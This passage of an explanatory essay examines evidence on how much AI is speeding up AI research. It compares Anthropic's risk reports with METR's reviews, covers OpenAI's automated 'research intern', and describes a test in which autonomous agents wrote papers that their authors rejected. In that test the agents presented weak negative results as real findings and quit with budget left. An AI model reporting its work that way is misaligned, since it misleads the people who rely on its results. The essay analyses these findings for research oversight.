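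| Date (2026) | Document | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private risk report | Central estimate just below 2 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| By early November | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 1.9 on benchmark scores |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model does not meet the threshold, though that is uncertain |
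| 10 November | Amended share prospectus | Threshold met, judging by expected future models |

Some of these conclusions only seem to conflict. According to Benzinga's (2026) summary of the public August report, Anthropic did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR's twofold figure compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace, and AI was not the only cause of that increase. METR's central figures attribute 80% of the increase to AI, which implies that AI sped up research by a factor of 1.67, consistent with Anthropic's view. Anthropic's two November documents also cover different things, one a single model and the other the company's expected progress.

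But METR and Anthropic disagreed about August. METR read both versions of the risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. One indicator in the private version implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote in that version that a factor above 2 was plausible. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. "Not yet by a factor of 2" may have been accurate, but it would have been more informative to say that the factor was roughly 2 and uncertain.

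Anthropic based its determination of 10 November on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The determination is a forecast by people with good information, but it is less conclusive than it seems because it adds no new measurement of what AI has already contributed.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has published less about its overall pace. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

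We can't convert a success rate like this into a speed-up without knowing how much human time the agents use. Suppose a task takes a researcher six hours. Giving it to an agent takes the researcher an hour of preparation and an hour of checking, and half the time the agent fails and the researcher has to do the task anyway. The researcher then spends an average of 2 + 3 = 5 hours per task, so an agent that succeeds on half its tasks makes the researcher only 1.2 times as productive.

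OpenAI also advertised in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that OpenAI's 81-page system card for GPT-5.6 Sol does not mention this. The July example shows one model helping to make another, but outsiders can't tell how OpenAI's researchers estimated the time saved or how often similar attempts had failed.

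### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could do a whole research project alone. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Anthropic's models, further credit for experiments on graphics chips, and web access. It could not look up the answers, because they weren't online. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

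Both author teams rejected the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed directions much like those of the human researchers. But they dismissed their hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-assembled or synthetic data sets, then presented these weak negative results as real findings.

The agents also used their resources badly. Each spent less than half of its $3,000, although it could see how much was left and had instructions to use it. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They went through dozens of rounds of revision with AI reviewers, but no reviewer recommended acceptance, and the agents responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. They stopped with hours left, even though their papers did not meet their own standard.

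A larger budget would probably not have fixed these papers, because the agents couldn't tell that they needed more experiments or a different approach. Self-improvement wins "given enough time" only if the system can use the time. The AI reviewers found many of the weaknesses that the human experts later raised, but the agents kept to the same unpromising approach, so the evaluator was not the main problem.

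The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own methods. Repeating the test on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold produced nearly all the same failures, so the first scaffold probably did not cause them. The models were also weaker than those Anthropic's staff were using by October. Still, the result fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI mostly assisted researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. An agent that fails as an independent researcher can be very useful to a person who chooses the question and notices when an approach has failed.

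### The missing comparison

The obvious way to measure what AI adds is to let some people use it, bar others from using it and compare the two groups. METR (2026) reported in February that its trial of this kind with software developers was becoming unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who gain the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, the trial underestimates the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably measure how much time developers spent when they ran several agents at once.

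More code and higher scores don't show that a company's latest model is better at improving AI systems than the one before. A company can produce more code because its agents write longer programs, and its scores can rise because it hired more people or bought more chips. Higher scores do show that the models have got better, but human researchers whose tools never changed would also release better models every year.

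METR has already seen some of the missing information: Anthropic's staff numbers, training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents over several years. If Anthropic published these as yearly growth rates, outsiders could test how much of the acceleration remained after accounting for people and chips. They would also need a figure for research computing, split by purpose. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

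The amount of computing that agents use matters because the same chips could have run experiments. Suppose a laboratory moves a fifth of its research computing from experiments to agents. In Greenblatt's formula, the loss of experiments alone slows progress by about 10%, so the agents have to add 20% to research labour to bring progress back to its earlier rate. Gains as large as those in METR's assessment would easily make up for this loss, but nobody outside the company knows how large a share of computing the agents use.

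Growth rates still could not show what would have happened without AI. An experiment could come closer without requiring anyone to give up AI. A laboratory could randomly assign 40 similar projects, half to teams with its newest model and half to teams with the model from a year earlier, and give both groups the same total computing. Suppose projects with the older model take ten weeks on average, with a standard deviation of five weeks in both groups. If the new model made the work 1.67 times as fast, the average would fall to six weeks. That four-week difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, so the laboratory would probably detect it. A 1.2-fold speed-up would shorten the average by only 1.7 weeks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

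One such experiment would show whether the newest model helps researchers more than the previous one did. To find out whether the gains are growing, the laboratory would have to repeat it with each new model on projects of similar difficulty, and publish the results even when the new model made no difference.
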